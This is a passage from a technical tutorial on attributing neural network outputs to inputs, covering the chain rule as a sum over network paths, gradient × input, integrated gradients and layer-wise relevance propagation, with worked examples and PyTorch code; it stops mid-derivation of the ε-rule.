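# Generalised chain rules for attributing neural network outputs to inputs

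## Background: crediting inputs, and the chain rule as a sum over paths

Feature attribution divides a neural network's output among the inputs that produced it. The inputs, or features, may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a film review or the letters of a DNA sequence, and the output may be the score for a single class, such as "dog". An attribution is a number assigned to a feature to represent its contribution to the chosen output. It is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if the feature lowered it. Attributions go by several other names, and *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) lists relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency.

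One way to get such numbers is to alter a feature, run the network again and see how the output changes. This takes a run for every feature, so 10,000 runs for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. A faster way is to send a signal backward from the output to all the inputs at once, using backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives when a network trains. Researchers have proposed many backward methods, usually each with its own rules and notation. A good number of them are backpropagation with the derivative replaced by some other function at every nonlinear step in the network.

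The choice of function matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Writing two methods in a common formula at least shows where their assumptions differ.

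### Sensitivity, contribution and the baseline

"How much does this input matter?" can mean two things, and a linear model is enough to separate them. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2018, imagine a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments:

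C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in the second investment returns about ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first, whatever the investor already holds. Suppose that x₁ is $100,000 and x₂ is $1,000. The predicted capital is $115,000, of which the first investment supplied $105,000 and the second $10,000 (the paper misprints this as $1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total). The first investment therefore contributed more, despite its smaller derivative. The derivative measures sensitivity, which an investor needs to know when deciding where to put the next dollar. To find out where the money came from, the investor needs the product of derivative and input, which measures contribution.

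Ancona and colleagues call the first kind of attribution "local" and the second "global". These labels can be confusing because most of the literature, including the tutorial by Nielsen and colleagues, calls an explanation local if it concerns a single prediction and global if it concerns the whole model. Both kinds of attribution above are local in that sense.

A contribution must also be measured against some reference input, called the baseline. For the figures of $105,000 and $10,000, the implicit baseline is an investor who put in nothing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, make this part of the definition, so that an attribution at input x is always relative to a baseline x̄. They reason that people assign blame to a cause by imagining its absence, but that we can't remove a network's input altogether and can only set it to a value that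 stands for "nothing there". That value is usually black for images and zero for many other inputs. It is never a perfect stand-in, since a pixel may be black because the photographed object is black. In some domains, zero is not the obvious choice. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, got sensible results by using the background frequencies of the four letters as the baseline, or by averaging over shuffled copies of the sequence.

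Given a baseline x̄, we can require completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the output at x minus the output at x̄. In the investment example, the attributions of $105,000 and $10,000 sum to the full difference between $115,000 and $0. Shrikumar and colleagues call this property "summation-to-delta". It is a weak requirement because it fixes the total but not how to split it among the inputs.

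### The derivative as a sum over network paths

In a linear model, the derivatives are the coefficients. In a neural network they have to be computed, and the generalised rule changes how this is done.

A network consists of units. A unit takes the values xᵢ of the units below it, multiplies each by a weight wⱼᵢ, and adds a constant bⱼ, its bias. The result is the pre-activation zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. The unit then outputs xⱼ = f(zⱼ), where f is a fixed nonlinear function, its nonlinearity. Three choices of f come up again and again:

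| Nonlinearity | f(z) | Derivative f′(z) | f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 1 for z > 0, 0 for z < 0 | 0 |
| tanh | (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ) | 1 − f(z)² | 0 |
| sigmoid | 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | f(z)·(1 − f(z)) | 1/2 |

ReLU is flat for every negative z, and tanh and sigmoid level off when z is far from zero in either direction. In these regions the derivative is zero or close to it, even if the unit's output is very different from its output at the baseline. This is one reason to try something other than the derivative.

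Now nudge xᵢ by a tiny amount δ. The pre-activation zⱼ moves by wⱼᵢδ, and the unit's output moves by f′(zⱼ)·wⱼᵢδ. So the derivative across one unit is wⱼᵢ·f′(zⱼ). Put an output unit y on top, with pre-activation z_y and a weight vⱼ on each hidden unit. Every hidden unit passes on its own share of the nudge, and the shares add up:

∂y/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢ·vⱼ) × (f′(zⱼ)·f′(z_y))

Each term belongs to one route from the input through a hidden unit to the output. Such a chain of connected units is a network path. More layers make the paths longer and more numerous, but the pattern stays the same:

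∂y/∂xᵢ = Σ over network paths p from xᵢ to y of (product of the weights on p) × (product of the f′(z) on p)

*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2023) traces the path sum to a 1974 result by Bauer, which holds for any graph of differentiable operations. The paper also points out that the sum can hide large effects that partly cancel. For example, if an input reaches the output by two paths whose products are 2 and −3, the derivative is only −1.

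Nobody computes the sum term by term. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units has a million paths from a single input to the output, but only 20,200 connections lie on them. Paths overlap, and backpropagation exploits this by factoring out what they share. It starts with a signal of 1 at the output. Going down, it computes for each unit j a backward signal sⱼ from the units k directly above it:

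sⱼ = Σₖ wₖⱼ·f′(zₖ)·sₖ

The signal that arrives at an input is the sum over all paths, and the amount of computation grows with the number of connections rather than the number of paths.

### Putting another function in place of the derivative

The factoring relies on one fact of arithmetic, that ab + ac = a(b + c). It does not require that the factors be derivatives. Du and colleagues use this freedom to change the operations: with a maximum in place of the sum, for example, the same backward sweep looks for the path that carries most of the gradient. Ancona and colleagues had earlier kept the operations and changed one of the factors. They replace f′(z) at each nonlinearity by a substitute function g(z) and leave the weights alone:

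∂ᵍy/∂xᵢ = Σ over network paths p from xᵢ to y of (product of the weights on p) × (product of the g(z) on p)

This is the modified derivative, which equals the ordinary derivative when g = f′. Multiplying it by xᵢ, or by xᵢ − x̄ᵢ if the method has an explicit baseline, gives the attribution. This is the same step from sensitivity to contribution as in the investment example.

Ancona and colleagues proposed the formula as a unified framework and proved that it covers ε-LRP and the "Rescale" version of DeepLIFT, which had been defined by separate layer-by-layer rules. ε-LRP multiplies a modified derivative by the input, with g equal to a nonlinearity's output divided by its input. DeepLIFT multiplies a modified derivative by the input's difference from the baseline, with g equal to the change in output divided by the change in input. Much of the DeepLIFT proof was already in place, since Shrikumar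 and colleagues had stated a "chain rule for multipliers" of the same form as the ordinary one. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which recasts backward attribution as a two-player game on the network, notes that the framework does not cover the αβ rule, a common variant of LRP.

Replacing f′ with another function g makes the derivative depend on how the network computes its function, whereas the ordinary derivative depends only on the function itself. For example, let g be the constant 1/2 and take x = 1. The modified derivative of ReLU(x) is 1/2. ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same function, but its path crosses two nonlinearities, so its modified derivative is 1/4. With g = f′, both derivatives are 1. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that attributions should be identical for networks that compute the same function, a requirement they call implementation invariance, and they reject LRP and DeepLIFT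 for violating it. The violation may matter less to someone who wants to explain a particular network, including its wiring.

The formula covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. A convolutional layer is a fully connected one in which many weights are zero and others repeat. A recurrent network, unrolled over its time steps, is a deep network that uses the same weights at each step. The formula requires that activations never multiply one another, as they do in the gates of an LSTM (a recurrent network with learned switches) and in the attention layers of transformers. The derivative of a·b with respect to a is b, which is neither a fixed weight nor the slope of a nonlinearity, so choosing g does not determine how to handle it.

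Pooling layers summarise small windows of an image. Average pooling is linear, so it needs no special rule. Max pooling outputs the largest value in the window, so it depends on several inputs, and a function of a single z cannot replace its derivative. Ancona and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient, which is 1 for the largest value and 0 for the others. This can violate completeness. Suppose a window holds the values (1, 0) at the baseline and (1, 3) at the input. The output rises from 1 to 3, but the second value, which has a gradient of 1 and rises from 0 to 3, gets a credit of 3 instead of 2. The DeepLIFT code in Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, instead compares the largest value at the input with the largest at the baseline. Here that gives the second value a factor of 2/3 and a credit of 2.

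### Two kinds of path, and a running example

The word "path" has a second use in this literature. An input path is a curve through input space from the baseline to the actual input. The simplest is the straight line x̄ + α(x − x̄), with α running from 0 to 1. The "path methods" of Sundararajan and colleagues, which include integrated gradients, average derivatives along input paths. A network path is a route through the network's connections for a fixed input. Each point on an input path is a complete input with its own forward pass, its own value of z at each unit, and therefore its own sum over network paths.

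A network small enough to work through by hand makes the different choices of g comparable:

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) − 1)

The input is x = (2, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0). The network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and one output unit. All connection weights are 1, and h₂ and the output unit each have a bias of −1.

| Unit | Pre-activation | z at the input | Output at the input | z at the baseline | Output at the baseline |
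|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | z₁ = x₁ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ | z₂ = x₂ − 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| y | z₃ = h₁ + h₂ − 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Each input has a single network path, so the sums have one term each:

- x₁ → h₁ → y, with modified derivative g(z₁)·g(z₃)
- x₂ → h₂ → y, with modified derivative g(z₂)·g(z₃)

The output is 2 at the input and 0 at the baseline, so the attributions from a complete method must sum to 2. The two inputs have the same value and the same weights, and only the bias at h₂ distinguishes them. Both paths share the factor g(z₃), so any difference between the inputs' modified derivatives must come from g(z₁) and g(z₂). All three units are active at the input, but h₂ and y have negative pre-activations at the baseline, so a method that evaluates the network only at the input never evaluates those two ReLUs in their flat region.

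### Overriding the gradient in code

Frameworks for neural networks let a programmer define an operation's forward and backward steps separately. The developer notes of PyTorch (2017), last updated in August 2026, explain how: write a subclass of `Function` with a `forward` method that computes the value and a `backward` method that receives the backward signal and returns it multiplied by whatever the programmer likes. For the running example this is enough:

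```python
import torch

def g(z):                          # the substitute function
    return (z > 0).float()         # here, ReLU's own derivative

class ReLUWithG(torch.autograd.Function):
    @staticmethod
    def forward(ctx, z):
        ctx.save_for_backward(z)
        return z.clamp(min=0)      # the output stays as it was

    @staticmethod
    def backward(ctx, signal):
        z, = ctx.saved_tensors
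        return signal * g(z)       # g(z) in place of f'(z)

relu = ReLUWithG.apply
x = torch.tensor([2., 2.], requires_grad=True)
y = relu(relu(x[0]) + relu(x[1] - 1) - 1)
y.backward()                       # x.grad holds the modified derivative
```

One changes the method by editing the body of `g`, which leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Any choice of `g` requires one forward and one backward pass, plus a forward pass on the baseline if `g` uses the values there. Ancona and colleagues gave a five-line version for TensorFlow, and JAX's `custom_vjp` provides the same facility. PyTorch's notes recommend testing a hand-written backward step against small finite differences, but here that test should fail whenever `g` differs from f′.

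A second technique leaves the backward step alone and rewrites the forward expression. To detach a quantity is to treat it as a constant in the backward pass while its value in the forward pass stays the same. For any nonlinearity f, the line

```python
out = z * g(z).detach() + (f(z) - z * g(z)).detach()
```

has the value f(z), because the two terms in z·g(z) cancel, and the derivative g(z), because only the first z is not a constant. When g(z) is f(z)/z the second term vanishes. What remains is the form that *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses for activation functions. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) likewise replaces the activation derivative with a detached multiplier, f(x)/(x + ε·sign(x)), where ε is a millionth and keeps the denominator away from zero.

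## Keeping the true derivative: gradient × input and integrated gradients

With g = f′, the modified derivative is the ordinary derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ, where F is the function that the network computes. Some methods stop there: saliency maps, for example, show the absolute value of the derivative at each pixel. Multiplying the signed derivative by the input gives gradient × input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016), the paper that introduced DeepLIFT, describes this product as a first-order Taylor approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. The approximation is exact if the slope stays constant from x to zero. Ancona and colleagues note that the product began as a way to sharpen attribution maps, and that it is unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself. On networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, gradient × input gives the same attributions as ε-LRP.

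In the running example, all three units are active at x = (2, 2), so f′ is 1 at each of them. The output's derivative with respect to each input is also 1, so gradient × input gives attributions of (2, 2). These sum to 4, but the output is 2.

### The share of the biases

Near (2, 2), each ReLU passes on its pre-activation unchanged, so the network computes

y = x₁ + (x₂ − 1) − 1 = x₁ + x₂ − 2

The missing −2 comes from the two biases. Like an input, a bias has paths to the output, though they start at the bias's own unit, so we can also multiply each bias by the output's derivative with respect to it. This derivative is f′(z₂)·f′(z₃) = 1 for the bias at h₂ and f′(z₃) = 1 for the bias at the output unit. Each bias is −1, so each gets a credit of −1, and all the credits sum to 2 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 2.

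Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that this works for every ReLU network:

F(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂F/∂bⱼ

If we multiply all the inputs and all the biases by some k > 0, every pre-activation in the first layer is also multiplied by k. Since ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z), the same is true of every output of that layer. Repeating the argument layer by layer up to F gives F(kx; kb) = k·F(x; b), and differentiating this with respect to k at k = 1 gives the identity.

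Other nonlinearities leave a remainder at each unit, f(z) − f′(z)·z, which Srinivas and Fleuret treat as an extra, implicit bias. This remainder can be most of the unit's output. For example, a tanh unit with z = 2 outputs 0.96, of which f′(z)·z accounts for 0.14 and the remainder for 0.82.

The biases matter in practice. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that the bias term alone gives more than 30% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. This is possible because the total credit of the biases is not a fixed constant but depends on which units are active, so it varies from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the offsets in batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using running averages, are often much larger than the explicit biases.

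Their method, FullGrad, adds the credits of the biases to the attribution map. This is possible in a convolutional network because a layer applies the same bias at every location, so the credits for that bias form an image. However, the map no longer sums to the output, because FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales each layer's map before adding it.

### Saturation

A unit on a flat stretch of f passes no credit to the units below, because its f′(z) is zero. This is saturation.

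Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one input, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2. But F is flat above x = 1, so the derivative at 2 is zero and gradient × input assigns the input zero attribution. An inactive ReLU can hide an effect in the same way. *Not Just a Black Box* has an example in which a hidden unit outputs 2 at the baseline and 0 at the input. This change is informative, but the derivative through the unit is zero.

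Srinivas and Fleuret interpret saturation as credit that has gone to the biases. When F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is saturated, the outer constant gets a credit of 1, and the input and the inner constant get 0. These credits sum to the output without a baseline, but they don't help someone who wants to know which input raised the output.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues keep the true derivative but evaluate it at many inputs. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along the straight input path from the baseline x̄ to x and multiplies the average by the change in the input:

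IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let φ(α) = F(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) be the output at position α on the path. By the chain rule,

φ′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ (x̄ + α(x − x̄))

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives Σᵢ IGᵢ, and integrating the left-hand side gives φ(1) − φ(0) = F(x) − F(x̄). The kinks in a ReLU network don't affect this result if the path crosses only finitely many of them, because single points contribute nothing to an integral. But if the path runs along a kink, the partial derivatives may not exist anywhere on it. This happens for max(x₁, x₂) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the split between the inputs depends on the software's convention for ties.

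In the running example, the path from (0, 0) to (2, 2) consists of the points (2α, 2α):

| Position on the path | h₁ | h₂ | Output unit | Derivatives for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 < α < 1/2 | active | inactive | inactive | (0, 0) |
| 1/2 < α < 1 | active | active | active | (1, 1) |

The average derivative is 1/2 for each input. Multiplying it by each input's change of 2 gives attributions of (1, 1), which sum to the output of 2. Gradient × input gave twice as much because it applied the slope at the end of the path to the whole path, including the half where the output stays at 0.

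Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Each point needs a forward and a backward pass. Completeness provides a check on whether there are enough points. In the running example, using only three points, at α = 1/3, 2/3 and 1, gives each input 4/3. The total is 8/3, well above the correct value of 2, so three points are too few.

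Averaging does not remove every effect of saturation. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) splits the path for an image classifier, Inception-v3, into a part where the output is still rising and a part where it has levelled off. The attributions from the two parts differ substantially. Those from the flat part are noisier, and the full attributions are closer to these than to the ones from the rising part. This is compatible with completeness because the terms of φ′(α) sum to nearly zero where the output is flat, but individual terms can still be large and of opposite sign.

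### Why no single g gives integrated gradients

Integrated gradients sets g = f′ at each point on the input path and sums over all network paths. It then averages the resulting products of slopes along the input path. Methods that replace f′ with a substitute function g instead assign each unit one number and multiply these numbers together.

Averaging f′ separately at each unit of the running example shows the difference. Along the input path, the averages are 1 at h₁, 1/2 at h₂ and 1/2 at the output unit. Used as values of g, they give x₁ the correct modified derivative, 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, but give x₂ only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The attributions become (1, 1/2) and no longer sum to 2. This happens because h₂ and the output unit switch on at the same point on the path, which separate averaging ignores. DeepLIFT also uses one average slope per unit, computed differently, and so only approximates integrated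 gradients.

However, integrated gradients can be divided among network paths, because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) uses this to define the conductance of a hidden unit as the part of the integrated gradients that flows through it. In the running example, h₁ and h₂ each have conductance 1.

### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for integrated gradients from axioms, on the grounds that experiments cannot easily separate a bad attribution from a badly behaved model. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, list which of them each method satisfies:

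| Axiom | Requirement | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature on which the function does not depend gets zero | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | Yes | Yes |
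| Completeness | The attributions sum to F(x) − F(x̄) | No | Yes |
| Linearity | The attributions for aF₁ + bF₂ are a times those for F₁ plus b times those for F₂ | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values at the input and at the baseline, they get equal attributions | Yes | Yes |

True derivatives satisfy implementation invariance because they depend only on the values of F. The derivative with respect to one input is the limit of (F(x + δ) − F(x))/δ as δ goes to 0, with δ added to that input. Backpropagation uses the network's internal structure, but by the chain rule it gives the same result for any network that computes F. Integrated gradients also satisfies implementation invariance, because it integrates these derivatives along an input path that does not depend on the network's structure.

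Sundararajan and colleagues give a pair of networks to test this:

- ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks compute the same function, since their expressions agree for x₁ ≥ 1 and both outputs are 0 for x₁ < 1. With a zero baseline and the input (3, 1), the output is constant along the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and has derivatives (1, −1) along the second half. Integrated gradients therefore gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks, whereas DeepLIFT gives them different attributions.

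The derivative computed in code can differ from the true derivative when a ReLU is at its kink. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) compares the function x with ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1, which equals x everywhere. At x = 1 both ReLUs are at their kink. With the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 there, backpropagation returns 1 for the first function and 0 for the second, so gradient × input differs too. Integrated gradients is unaffected because the derivatives disagree only at a single point.

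The axiom also applies only to networks that receive the same numbers as input. Suppose we subtract 1 from both inputs of the running example and adjust the biases to keep the output the same. The derivatives are still (1, 1), but the inputs fall from (2, 2) to (1, 1), so gradient × input does too. Armenta cites a 2019 proof by Kindermans and colleagues that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT can also change under such a shift. Integrated gradients change if the baseline stays at zero, because zero now represents a different original input. If the baseline shifts with the inputs, the attributions stay the same.

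### Do the axioms single out one method?

The proof of completeness works for any input path, so all path methods are complete. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, sensitivity (b) and implementation invariance together. They took this from a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman on dividing a project's cost among its participants.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demands rise and that nobody pays a negative share, and neither assumption holds for neural networks. A method whose path doubles back also satisfies the four axioms, but it lies outside the theorem's class and can give negative credit to an input that only ever raises the output. The paper repairs the claim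 by adding an axiom that forbids negative attributions when the function never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input. For smooth functions, this leaves only the path methods whose paths never double back, and averages of them.

This is still a large family. The straight line is its simplest member and preserves symmetry, but the Shapley–Shubik method preserves symmetry too. It switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over all possible orders. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1, 0) because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line, while Shapley–Shubik gives (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, and they object to Shapley–Shubik mainly because it takes so much computation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution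 Method* (2023) later gave four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, but this favours the method only for readers who find those axioms compelling.

Some reasonable requirements also conflict with completeness. Srinivas and Fleuret want attributions to depend only on the local linear formula, so that they stay constant wherever the formula does. They prove that, in general, one number per input cannot both meet this requirement and be enough, together with the input, to recover the output. A linear function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters, including its constant, so D numbers are too few to specify them all. In the running example, the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2 applies at both (2, 2) and (3, 2), but integrated gradients is (1, 1) at the first point and (2, 1) at the second. The corresponding average derivatives are (1/2, 1/2) and (2/3, 1/2). Such shifts are to be expected, because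 a measure of contribution depends on everything between the baseline and the input, though Srinivas and Fleuret find them counter-intuitive.

### Networks without biases

If a ReLU network has no biases, gradient × input is complete, by the identity above. Hesse and colleagues prove that it also equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Scaling the input by α > 0 scales every pre-activation by α, so no unit switches on or off between the baseline and the input. The derivative is therefore constant along this path, and its average is its value at x. This means one backward pass is enough, instead of the 20 to 300 that integrated gradients would otherwise need. Without its biases, the running example becomes ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂)). It outputs 4 at (2, 2), and both methods give (2, 2).

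The proof covers any nonlinearity made of two straight pieces that meet at the origin, as well as average and max pooling. To measure the cost of dropping the biases, Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers on ImageNet with and without them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring ones:

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Gap between the two attribution methods with biases | Gap without biases |
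|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 (a variant) | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowers accuracy by 0.19 to 1.44 percentage points. The gap between gradient × input and a numerical approximation of integrated gradients, measured as the mean relative difference, is very large in the ordinary networks, so gradient × input is a poor substitute for integrated gradients there. The gap almost vanishes without biases, and the remainder is due to numerical error in the approximation.

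The saving matters most when attributions are part of the training objective, for example to discourage a network from relying on certain features, because training then requires new attributions at every step. Hesse and colleagues compared their bias-free method with Expected Gradients, a variant of integrated gradients that samples its baselines. Training a ResNet-50 was about 130 times slower with Expected Gradients, using 32 samples per step, than with the bias-free method.

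The method is less useful for explaining an existing network, since deleting its biases would change its predictions. A network without biases must also output zero for a zero input. The result holds only for the zero baseline, under which any feature with value zero receives an attribution of zero. Hesse and colleagues advise checking whether each new model needs biases.

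## Output divided by input: layer-wise relevance propagation

Integrated gradients keeps the true derivative but needs many backward passes, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one. In its basic form, LRP equals the input times a modified derivative with g(z) = f(z)/z, a unit's output divided by its pre-activation. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed LRP without using derivatives in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wanted to divide the output among the units of each layer in turn, from the top of the network down to the pixels.

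### Sharing the output backward

In LRP, a unit's attribution is called its relevance, R. The relevance of the output unit is the output itself. Each unit passes its relevance to the units that feed it, and a lower unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives. Bach and colleagues require the amounts that a unit passes down to add up to its own relevance. The total is then the same in every layer, a property they call conservation, so the input attributions sum to the output. Conservation coincides with completeness when the output at the baseline is zero.

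Conservation alone allows misleading attributions. The linear model 3x₁ − x₂ outputs 2 at (1, 1). If we share the output in proportion to the absolute size of each term, the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5. These sum to 2, but x₂ gets credit for raising an output that it lowered. Bach and colleagues use a similar counterexample to argue that the shares should carry signs.

Their rule therefore uses signed contributions. Unit j contributes wₖⱼxⱼ to the pre-activation zₖ of a unit k above it, so it receives that fraction of k's relevance:

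Rⱼ = Σₖ (wₖⱼxⱼ / zₖ) · Rₖ

If a contribution has the opposite sign to zₖ, the relevance changes sign as it passes to the layer below. The nonlinearity does not appear in the rule. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) explains that, in ReLU layers, relevance passes through the nonlinearity unchanged. Bach and colleagues consider this an advantage because f need not be differentiable or even continuous.

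### What the biases take

The pre-activation zₖ includes the bias bₖ, so the contributions of the units below don't add up to zₖ. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) treats the bias as the weight from an extra unit whose output is always 1. This unit receives the share bₖ/zₖ of the relevance and has nothing below it, so the relevance stops there. The other units together receive

Rₖ · (1 − bₖ/zₖ)

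If the bias has the same sign as zₖ, they receive less than Rₖ. If it has the opposite sign, they receive more. Both biases in the running example are negative while the pre-activations are positive:

| Unit | Its relevance | Passed to units below | Passed to the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 2 to h₁, 1 to h₂ | −1 |
| h₁ | 2 | 2 to x₁ | 0 |
| h₂ | 1 | 2 to x₂ | −1 |

The attributions are (2, 2) and the biases absorb −2, which is the same division that gradient × input gave.

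Conservation among the inputs is therefore only approximate in a network with biases. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) suggest testing LRP code by setting all the biases to zero and checking that the attributions sum exactly to the output.

Bach and colleagues also allow a bias's relevance to be spread over the units below. If we spread it equally in the running example, h₁ gets 1.5 and h₂ gets 0.5, and the attributions become (1.5, 0.5), which do sum to 2. However, equal spreading can give relevance to an input whose value is zero, whereas the input times a modified derivative is then zero for any choice of g.

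### The ε-rule

The fraction wₖⱼxⱼ/zₖ is very large when zₖ is close to zero. To keep it bounded, Bach and colleagues add a small constant ε to the size of the denominator:

Rⱼ = Σₖ wₖⱼxⱼ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

Here sign(0) counts as +1. This is the ε-rule, and LRP with this rule in every layer is ε-LRP. The constant ε absorbs relevance too, and if it is very large, almost nothing reaches the inputs. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* notes that relevance is lost mainly at units whose incoming contributions are weak or contradict one another, so a large ε tends to leave only the most prominent features.

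How large is ε in practice? The CLEVR-XAI benchmark uses 0.001. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of microscope images of tissue, uses 1 in the final layer and a different rule in the convolutional layers. In the running example, the attributions depend on ε as follows:

| ε | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
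|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 1.998 | 1.997 |
| 0.1 | 1.81 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

A value of 0.001 makes almost no difference here. A value of 1 removes more than half of each attribution and takes more from x₂, whose hidden unit has the smaller pre-activation.

### Why this is a modified derivative

Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence with g(z) = f(z)/z by induction, from the output downward. They assume that ε is small enough to ignore.

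Let sⱼ be the backward signal at unit j, with g in place of f′. It is 1 at the output, and below that

sⱼ = Σₖ wₖⱼ · g(zₖ) · sₖ

The claim is that Rⱼ = xⱼ·sⱼ at every unit.

1. At the output unit, the relevance is the output y and the signal is 1, so R = y·1 and the claim holds.
2. Suppose that it holds for every unit k in some layer, so that Rₖ = xₖ·sₖ. For a unit j in the layer below, the LRP rule gives Rⱼ = Σₖ (wₖⱼxⱼ/zₖ)·xₖ·sₖ.
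3. Take xⱼ out of the sum and group xₖ with zₖ. This gives Rⱼ = xⱼ · Σₖ wₖⱼ·(xₖ/zₖ)·sₖ.
4. Since xₖ = f(zₖ), the ratio xₖ/zₖ is g(zₖ). The sum is therefore sⱼ, and Rⱼ = xⱼ·sⱼ.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 down to the inputs gives Rᵢ = xᵢ·sᵢ, where sᵢ is the modified derivative ∂ᵍy/∂xᵢ.

The proof is short because it tracks relevance divided by activation instead of relevance itself. The linear step then has no fraction and becomes ordinary backpropagation, which multiplies this ratio by the weights. The nonlinear step, which passed relevance through unchanged, now multiplies the ratio by f(z)/z. Arras and colleagues prove the two steps separately, so a programmer can check each kind of layer on its own.

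We can also see the cancellation on a single network path. Along xᵢ → hⱼ → y, the relevance is the output times one share per layer:

y · (w_yⱼhⱼ/z_y) · (wⱼᵢxᵢ/zⱼ) = xᵢ · (wⱼᵢ·w_yⱼ) · (hⱼ/zⱼ) · (y/z_y)

The right-hand side consists of the input, the weights on the path and one value of g per nonlinearity. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, call such paths walks and take their relevance as the basic quantity. Ordinary LRP sums over all walks between an input and the output. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues also sum over only the walks that pass through chosen units in several layers.

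They tested this on a small network trained on handwritten digits. They removed groups of units from two layers, separately and together, to measure the part of the output that depends on both groups. The groups' joint relevance correlated at 0.95 with this effect, compared with 0.46 for the sum of their separate relevances. With three layers, the correlations fell to 0.45 and 0.01. Adding up the relevance of individual units loses information that the paths contain.

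### ε inside g, and the case z = 0

The assumption that ε is negligible turns out to be unnecessary. If we keep ε in step 2, the same proof works with

g(z) = f(z) / (z + ε·sign(z))

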